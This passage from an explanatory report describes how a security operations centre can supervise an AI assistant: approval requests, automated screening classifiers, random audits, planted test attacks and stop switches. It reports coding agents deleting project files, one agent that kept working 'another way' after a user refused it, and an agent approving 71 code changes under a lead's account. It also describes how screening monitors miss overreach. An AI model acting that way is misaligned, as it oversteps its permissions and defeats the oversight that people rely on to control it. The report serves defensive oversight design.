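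Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to cause it, and 83 describe a weakness. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and the approval request was uninformative in 31, with six reports involving both.

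The study has no comparison group, and people rarely post about damage they prevented, so it can't show how often review fails. Failures of review contributed to fewer reports than mistakes by the model (168) or flaws in the surrounding software (218). In the 80 cases of automatic approval, nobody was asked, so these weren't cases of tired people approving the wrong thing. Zhong and colleagues think users accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In one report, a user had turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

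An analyst may not have permission to switch approvals off, but she can get the same result by clicking without reading.

### An experiment with permission rules

One possible remedy is to let people set rules in advance, so that they have fewer requests to answer. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 participants who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an AI agent tried to take 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were unwanted, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

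One group approved or refused every action. In another, a language model approved eight necessary actions and sent the other ten, including all the unwanted ones, to the participant. The remaining participants wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule allowed the action, required the agent to ask first, or forbade it.

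| | Approved every action (34 people) | Automated review first (44 people) | Wrote their own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions that ran | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Requests for unwanted actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules stopped the fewest unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and their rules allowed the other 15. In 56 requests, the agent asked to do something the participant had earlier said it should never do, and several participants approved a total of 24 of these.

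Only the difference between the rule writers and the people who approved every action was statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The approval rates are also not fully comparable, because the rule writers answered only the requests their own rules sent back to them. Yan added more rule writers after random assignment ended, but the 16 who had been randomly assigned showed a similar pattern.

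Fatigue doesn't explain these results well, because the whole session took about 11 minutes and the people who received the most requests refused the largest share of the unwanted ones. The rule writers may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan didn't collect participants' reasons. All three groups felt very much in control, so a SOC shouldn't take its analysts' confidence as a sign that review is working.

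### What an approval request leaves out

A rested reviewer can still approve something harmful if the request doesn't show what will happen. Approval requests from coding agents usually show a command, and the same command can have very different effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run. Similarly, if a program has a malicious component, approving a request to build it may also let the build read the user's login keys and change her system settings.

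Some approval requests cover more than the immediate action. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to replace one word in a file. The agent asks her to approve a dense line of code and offers an option to stop asking about commands of that kind. If she chooses that option to save time, she also agrees to edits she hasn't seen.

The same problem can arise in a SOC. Suppose at three in the morning the assistant asks to disable an account called svc-07 because the account has logged in to 40 servers within a minute. The request includes the account's name and the reason, but leaves out that the nightly backups run under it. The analyst approves, and the backups stop. Her decision was reasonable given the information she had, and concentrating harder wouldn't have helped.

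An explanation from the assistant may not help the reviewer either. Many of the SOC practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted to see an assistant's reasoning and sources. But one engineer pointed out that a language model can produce a good argument for a wrong conclusion, and an analyst warned that the sources it cites aren't always reliable. A persuasive explanation could therefore make a reviewer more likely to approve a bad request.

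Even if every request is clear, a reviewer who approves them one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. In the invented organisation, one analyst might approve a rule that silences false alarms from the backup server. The next day, another might give the backup account access to more folders, and a third might allow the server to contact a new storage company. Each change is sensible, but together they let someone copy the company's files out of the network without raising an alert.

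An analyst can't check every combination. Twenty approvals a day contain 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and these three changes weren't made on the same day. The analyst would have to notice that all three concern the backup server.

Refusing one step may not stop the sequence either. A participant in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set.

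### Over-reliance and loss of skill in SOCs

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently, is a particular danger with the closures that the invented assistant recommends. The chosen model wrongly closes one attack every five days. Even if all of these attacks are among the 480 closures a day that need confirming, only about one in 2,400 of those closures is wrong. An analyst who confirms every closure without reading it will almost always be right, so she will learn to see checking as a waste of time. A more accurate assistant would make this problem worse, because there would be even fewer mistakes to find.

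Thurner and colleagues asked SOC practitioners to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few practitioners admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. One SOC manager expected people to skip a review once because the tool had been working well, then keep skipping it until the model was making the decisions without anyone having agreed to this.

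The practitioners mostly blamed human factors. Inexperienced analysts trust a model's suggestions more readily, and overworked or exhausted analysts are tempted to accept them. Sharing a decision with a machine can also make people feel less responsible for it. Some practitioners thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others considered models most useful for junior staff. If both are right, the junior staff who rely most on the assistant are also the least able to check it.

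A majority wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense if people have spare attention. If the invented organisation's assistant wrongly passed on 10% of harmless alerts instead of 3%, analysts would have about 209 escalations a day. At 12 minutes each, checking them would take 42 of the team's 43 hours. Even if the extra caution prevented every miss, it would catch only one more attack every five days.

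Over time, analysts may lose the ability to check the assistant at all. One analyst expected this and asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" He feared that a SOC would eventually train a generation of analysts who could not work without language models. None of the practitioners reported that this had already happened.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They cite an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more of a job a machine does, the less its operator practises, so she is least prepared when the machine fails and she has to take over. They also cite research linking prolonged AI use to weaker skills and reduced vigilance. The article is a position paper and reports no experiment, and much of the research it reviews comes from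 outside security.

The argument is still plausible for a SOC, where new analysts have traditionally learned by triaging ordinary alerts. If the assistant closes almost all of them, a new analyst starts with the 70 it couldn't settle, without having seen the thousands of harmless events that show what is normal. But AI can also help people learn. The security chief of one large company told Thurner and colleagues that a language model had made training new employees much faster, with exercises matched to their skill level. He didn't say whether those employees can work without it.

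### From software developers to security analysts

Most of this evidence comes from outside SOCs. The fatigue model, the reports of file damage and the survey on permission requests all concern coding agents, and the participants in the permission-rule experiment were members of the public. The SOC interviews record what practitioners think and say they do, not how well they check.

The percentages therefore can't be applied to analysts. An analyst may be more careful than a developer, because judging suspicious events is her job and she is trained for it, while a developer treats an approval request as an interruption to her own project. But a developer chose the task and knows roughly what the agent should do next, whereas an analyst often has to judge an alert about a system she has never used. The analyst may also be working at night, and the attacker may be trying to mislead her.

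The general problems probably carry over to a SOC. An unclear command is just as unclear there, and Thurner and colleagues cite earlier research showing that analysts were already fatigued by too many alerts. They suggest a better test, in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. Researchers could vary whether the model gives reasons, sources or a level of confidence, to see which of these make people rely on it too much.

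### When review still works

People in these studies could often tell good requests from bad ones. In Yan's experiment, those who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the unwanted ones, taking about eight seconds per decision on average. All the requests described the action in plain language, including the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved.

They were also stricter when more was at stake. Of those who decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain more privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests.

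Even an unreliable reviewer can be valuable when a mistake is expensive. Suppose the assistant wants to isolate the login server, and there is a one-in-seven chance that the attack is real. Isolating it at once costs $429,000 on average. If an analyst decides instead and approves 40% of needless isolations, the average cost falls to $214,000. With an analyst who never makes a mistake, it would be $43,000, so the organisation has a strong financial reason to help its analysts decide well.

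It is less clear how few requests a reviewer should get. In Yan's experiment, cutting the number from 18 to ten brought no improvement, so fewer requests alone aren't enough. But a person with hundreds of requests a day can't investigate each one. In the invented organisation, requests to isolate the login server, wipe a computer or exceed the limit on laptop isolations might come to three a day. An analyst could spend half an hour on each and phone the person who runs the affected system.

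Reading the 480 recommended closures is a much worse use of her time. Each one costs $5 to read and, at the earlier cost of $20,000 per missed attack, reading it prevents an average loss of about $8 at most. This is worthwhile only if she would recognise at least 60% of the wrong closures, which is a lot to expect when she has two minutes for each closure and almost never finds a wrong one.

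## Arranging supervision and changing it over time

The invented organisation's analysts have time to review about three major requests closely each day. For everything else the assistant does, the SOC has to choose between a brief check, a check afterwards and an automated check.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | A good use in the invented organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
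| A person approves the action first | Harm that the request makes visible | Harm that the request leaves out | Isolating the login server |
| The action waits, and a person can cancel it | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Everything, if nobody looks | Changing a detection rule |
| A person reviews the action afterwards | Common faults, and mistakes that somebody can still undo | Most rare mistakes, and harm that nobody can undo | Closing alerts |
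| A person approves a whole plan | Wrong goals and needless steps | Departures from the plan | Rebuilding servers after an attack |
| Rules or a second model screen each action | Known dangers, at any hour | Whatever the screen has no information about | Every change the agent requests |

These arrangements work best together. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common order in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows harmless ones, and sends the rest to a person. The paper offers no measurements, but the order makes sense because if permissions came first, a broad one could let through an action that a later rule forbids.

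A delay suits changes that aren't urgent. If the assistant wants to turn off alerts from a detection rule that fires too often, the software can announce the change to the SOC and apply it 24 hours later unless somebody cancels. The delay gives no protection when nobody reads the announcements, such as over a weekend.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is too late to prevent some kinds of harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that showed a coding agent which files each command had changed, so that the agent could undo any damage. Of 102 tasks with a hidden destructive step, 35% still ended in harm. A separate reviewer might do better than the agent that made the change, but could not undo the leak of a password that had already left the network.

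People seem to read plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission requests. Some users probably rejected plans because they wanted a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

An agent may also depart from an approved plan. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the best system followed 70.1% of individual constraints but met every constraint in only 19.0% of tasks. Software should therefore compare each action with the plan. If an analyst has approved rebuilding eight servers, the software should stop the agent if it tries to rebuild a ninth.

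An approval also has to come from a person. The same paper cites a study of a financial-technology startup in which an agent using the technical lead's account gave the only approval for 71 of 263 software changes. The invented organisation's analysts should approve requests with a physical security key or on a phone the agent can't access.

### Approval requests that state the consequences

The earlier request to disable svc-07 left out that the nightly backups run under that account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that tested whether better requests help. Eighty volunteers were asked to approve or refuse actions proposed by an AI agent. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoices into a file and then asks to send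 it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, but the contents break the user's rule.

Each volunteer used one of four kinds of request and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
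| The exact action, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving people the facts accounted for nearly three quarters of the improvement. The consequence statement seemed to help further, but after statistical adjustment its effect could range from a 19.7-point reduction in harmful approvals to a 3.8-point increase. It didn't help when harm depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions whether they saw the log or the statement.

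These rates may not carry over to analysts, who aren't unpaid volunteers and for whom harmful requests don't make up half of the total. If they do, and an alert on the login server has a one-in-seven chance of being a real attack, reducing the share of needless isolations a reviewer approves from 55% to 24.2% would lower the average cost per request from $279,000 to $147,000. A full log would account for most of that saving, so the organisation should start by including the relevant records in the request.

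A better request about svc-07 would read: "This account runs the backups of 40 servers. If you disable it now, tonight's backups will stop. It has logged in to the same 40 servers at this hour every night this month." Each sentence should link to the record that supports it. The software should take these facts from the job scheduler and the login records, because the assistant could repeat its own mistake in a summary. If a record is missing, the software should note that in the request.

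Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. An analyst who refuses to disable svc-07 could then also tell the agent not to stop the backups any other way.

### How often automated screening fails

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that can handle most of the approval requests their coding agents would otherwise send to the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's version, in which rules allow actions such as reading files and a classifier judges riskier ones. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them.

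The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its task, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

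Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's version in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The reviewing model caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It also caught 99.3% of artificial prompt injections across three kinds of attack, or 90.2% when deletion and data tampering are included. They warn that the system does not guarantee security, because testers managed to mislead it.

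BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, reports a far worse result from another experiment, which deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the overreaching actions. Some never reached the classifier because a rule had already allowed them, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of those it judged.

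The miss rate therefore depends heavily on the test, and a SOC has to measure its own rate. If the invented organisation's agent overreached once a week, a screen that missed 17% of overreaching actions would let one through about every six weeks.

People can be worse than auto mode at catching dangerous commands. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose and had to read raw commands. In Yan's experiment, where plain sentences described each action, people refused 60% of the unwanted ones.

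Even so, the comparison is a good reason to put a screen in front of routine requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, so a SOC that uses Claude Code may be relying on this screen without having decided to.

### Why two models can make the same mistake

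If two reviewers each missed 5% of harmful actions independently, both would miss only 0.25%. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same actions. In ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark of 1,247 alerts, 12% of attacks got past all five agent designs. If their errors had been independent, only 4% would have. All five ran on the same model, so they shared its tendencies in judging what is harmless. Models from different developers may share some of these tendencies, because developers train them on similar text.

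Different models also make the same mistake when they lack the same fact. As with the setup script in the previous section, even a very capable reviewer can't tell what a command will do by reading only the command.

Wu and colleagues paired each of their 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless version that used the same command. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Auto mode, running on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own classifier, reduced this to 62.7%. A stricter reviewer that read the whole conversation reduced it to 17.6%, but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. The researchers' system first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the reviewer what had changed. This reduced harm to 7.8% and blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. They designed the benchmark around the weakness that their system fixes, so other systems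 may do better elsewhere.

A person can share the blind spot too. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16.

In the invented organisation, a second model that reads the same request about svc-07 will probably approve it too. Giving the second model the backup schedule would help more than adding a third model. A SOC can test a change to a detection rule before making it, which it can't do when isolating a server. The software can run the proposed rule on last month's logs and list the alerts it would have silenced, including any that turned out to be attacks.

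### What random checks find

Many SOCs would supervise closed alerts by reading a random sample. Take the candidate with 95% detection, which closes about 1,950 alerts a day and misses one attack every two days. If analysts check 50 closed alerts a day, the expected number of missed attacks in the sample is:

**50 × 0.5 ÷ 1,950 ≈ 0.013 a day**

or one about every 78 days. The organisation's chosen model misses only one attack every five days, so the same sample would contain one about every 193 days. The analyst would still have to recognise it.

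A sample this small can't show that the assistant is getting worse, either. If the first candidate's miss rate doubled, the expected number of missed attacks found in three months would rise from 1.2 to 2.3, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

Random checks find common faults quickly. If the assistant loses access to one set of logs and starts closing 5% of its alerts because its searches return nothing, a random sample of 50 alerts would include at least one of these 92% of the time. Checking 20 alerts a day would find one within three days 95% of the time, so the organisation can reduce its sample to 20.

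The analyst should decide on each of these alerts before seeing the assistant's verdict. This stops her from simply agreeing with the assistant and keeps her in practice at triage.

### Planted attacks and critical systems

To measure missed attacks, the SOC needs some attacks it already knows about. An engineer can take past attacks, change the names and times, and plant two a day in the live queue. That gives the SOC 60 known attacks over a month, while a random sample of the queue would probably contain none.

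If the chosen model's miss rate is still 2%, it will miss four or more of the 60 in only about 3% of months. If the rate has risen to 10%, it will miss that many in 86% of months. Four misses in a month is therefore a good threshold for an alarm. A threshold of one would cause too many false alarms, because even at a 2% miss rate the model will miss at least one in 70% of months.

The engineer should plant the attacks on laptops set aside for testing, so that the agent doesn't isolate a laptop that an employee is using. Neither the agent nor the analysts must be able to read the list of planted attacks. Only the engineer should be able to change the list, because an intruder who could add to it might disguise a real attack as a test.

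Planted cases can also test the analysts, who confirm 480 recommended closures a day. Their review is worthwhile only if they recognise at least 60% of the wrong closures. The engineer can plant two wrong closures a day, or 60 a month. If the analysts catch fewer than 36 of those, their time is better spent elsewhere. The analysts should know about the tests. The planted closures may also keep them more alert, since they would otherwise see at most one wrong closure every few days.

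The organisation should read every closure that concerns a critical system, perhaps 60 a day, and very few of the others. About one in 9,650 of the chosen model's closures is a missed attack. At $20,000 per missed attack, reading an ordinary closure costs $5 and prevents an average loss of about $2 at most. A missed attack on the login server costs at least $300,000, so reading a closure that concerns it prevents an average loss of up to $31. A five-minute check of such a closure costs $12.50, which is worth its cost if the analyst recognises at least 40% of the missed attacks.

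### When to widen the assistant's autonomy

A new assistant should start by recommending actions and gain autonomy for one type of decision at a time. A common suggestion is to base this on how often people approve its proposals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a practitioner's rule that an agent may take a type of action alone once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, except that irreversible actions always need approval. Nobody has tested the 95% threshold, and it seems a poor one. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, so an agent could reach 95% because people approve its proposals without reading them.

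The SOC should ask for evidence that the assistant's decisions were right. An assistant may close a type of alert alone if fewer than one in 4,000 of the alerts it closes is an attack. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take 12,000 carefully checked closures without a mistake. For a type of alert that occurs five times a day, collecting that many would take more than six years.

Planted attacks are much quicker. If at most 0.5% of alerts of that type are attacks, and the assistant misses at most 5% of those, then the share of missed attacks is about:

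**0.005 × 0.05 = 1 in 4,000**

An engineer can run 60 varied attacks in the separate test system in a day. If none are missed, the result supports a miss rate below 5%. To run this test for the nightly backups, she would need 60 different ways of stealing data that look like a backup.

For laptop isolations, the main question is whether the agent picks the right machine. The organisation could at first require an analyst to approve each isolation. At about 23 laptop alerts a day, analysts would have checked 300 requests after two weeks. If the agent picked the right laptop every time, its error rate is probably below 1%, and it can start isolating laptops alone within its limit.

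The permission should expire after three months unless somebody renews it, because the systems, the attackers and the staff will have changed by then.

### When to narrow it

Widening can wait for a meeting, but narrowing has to happen at once. The SOC should therefore agree in advance which events cause it.

When the model version changes, even if the provider gave no notice, the software should suspend all independent decisions until the new version has passed the organisation's test. Where possible, the old version should keep working in the meantime.

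If the assistant misses a planted attack, it can only recommend closing alerts of that type until an engineer has found the cause. If it misses four in a month, this restriction applies to every type of alert.

If the model normally refuses two in every 100 malware requests and this rises to six or more, that kind of work moves to the fallback model.

If analysts suddenly start confirming closures in five seconds, they have probably stopped reading. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the full facts took a median of more than 30 seconds per decision. When analysts approve without reading, the assistant is effectively acting alone. If the head of the SOC would not have allowed that, she has to reduce the number of requests or change who answers them.

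Wrongly isolating a server or losing an important log source should have the same effect as a missed attack. But the organisation can't withdraw everything at once, because confirming all 1,930 closures a day would take 64 hours and the analysts have only 43. If every type goes back to recommendations, the analysts should start with the critical systems and send the rest through the fallback model.

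### Who may stop the agent at night

The on-call analyst must be able to stop the agent at any hour without asking anyone. The post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack, which Lee summarises for SANS, likewise calls for named human owners and shutdown authority arranged in advance. The organisation should also promise not to blame the analyst for a needless stop, or she may hesitate when one is needed.

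She needs two switches. The first disables the account through which the agent makes changes. She loses little by using it, because she is awake and can isolate a laptop herself. The second also stops triage, which is a much greater loss because about 83 alerts arrive every hour and one analyst can read only 30. She should use the second switch only if she no longer trusts the assistant's verdicts, for instance because planted text has changed some of them.

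Both switches must work even when the agent doesn't respond, so they should run on a separate system that it can't change. Some stops can be automatic. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In the invented organisation, three blocked requests in a row could trigger the first switch and page the analyst. The agent should restart only after its owner has recorded what went wrong.

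If the main model is at fault, the fallback model takes over triage. If both are off, fixed rules should sort the queue. Alerts from decoys and critical systems come first, then severe alerts, and known harmless types wait until morning. With everyone working on alerts, the day's staff could briefly read about 1,290 of the 2,000 alerts. The team should work this way for half a day every month, partly to find out which alerts it would have to leave unread.

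### Owners, records and the law

A commentary in SC Media points out that an AI agent can't carry liability, so the people and organisations that deployed it are responsible. It lists what customers, regulators and courts will ask after an incident, including what access the agent had, how quickly the company could stop it, and who authorised it, for which "the security operations centre" isn't a good enough answer.

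In the invented organisation, the head of the SOC decides what the assistant may do alone and is accountable for the results. One engineer manages its access and limits. A second engineer plants the attacks, so that nobody evaluates her own work. An analyst who approves a request is accountable for how she judged the information in it, while the engineer who designed the request is accountable for any information it left out.

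The records should allow someone who wasn't there to reconstruct a decision. For each one, the software stores:

- the alert, and the search results exactly as the model received them
- the name and version of the model, and the version of its instructions
- the action requested, and the limits in force at the time
- what the analyst saw, what she decided and how long she took
- what happened next, including any reversal

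These records contain passwords and planted text, so only a few people should be able to open them. Once a month, an analyst can pick an old decision at random and try to explain it from the records alone.

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An assistant that only sorts alerts and contains attacks is therefore probably exempt from this requirement, even in a power company. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but is not binding, so a company in one of these sectors should still ask a lawyer.

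The exception may not cover an assistant that also does other work. The list separately includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, so a tool that scores staff as possible insider threats might count as one, even though its purpose is security.

The duty for the listed uses was due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the duty starts on 2 August 2028. Organisations that use a high-risk system will have to assign its oversight to trained people with the necessary authority and keep its logs for at least six months. Both rules are also sensible for a SOC that the Act doesn't cover.

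Other laws apply whether or not a SOC uses AI. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, the management of organisations in sectors such as energy and health must approve and oversee their cybersecurity measures. These organisations must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, which is hard to do if nobody can reconstruct what the agent did.

### The supervision plan

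The first table covers an ordinary day in the invented organisation.

| Decision | Supervision | Analysts' hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 70 alerts passed on | An analyst investigates each one | 14 |
| 60 closures on critical systems | An analyst confirms each one in five minutes | 5 |
| 420 other recommended closures | An analyst confirms each one in two minutes | 14 |
| 1,450 closures by the assistant alone | An analyst judges 20 at random before seeing the verdict | 0.7 |
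| Laptop isolations | The agent acts alone, up to five an hour, and an analyst reviews each with its alert | Included above |
| Three major requests, such as isolating the login server | An analyst approves or refuses, with the consequences and records in front of her | 1.5 |
| Changes to detection rules | Trial on last month's logs, then a 24-hour delay | A few minutes |
| Four planted cases, two in the queue and two among the closures | An engineer prepares them and records the results | 1.4 |

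This takes about 37 of the 43 hours available. The second table covers changes and emergencies.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Widening autonomy | The head of the SOC decides, for one type of decision at a time and for three months |
| Evidence for closing a type of alert alone | No misses in 60 varied test attacks |
| Evidence for isolating laptops alone | No wrong laptop in 300 approved requests |
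| New model version | No independent decisions until it passes the test |
| Missed planted attacks | One narrows that type of alert, and four in a month narrow all types |
| Six refusals in 100 malware requests | The fallback model takes over that work |
| Approvals within a few seconds | The head of the SOC reduces the requests or changes the reviewer |
| Fewer than 36 of 60 planted wrong closures caught | Analysts stop confirming the 420 ordinary closures and spend the 14 hours on critical systems |
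| Stopping the agent | The on-call analyst, at any hour, without asking |
| Restarting it | The head of the SOC, after recording the cause |
| No working model | Decoys and critical systems first, practised for half a day every month |
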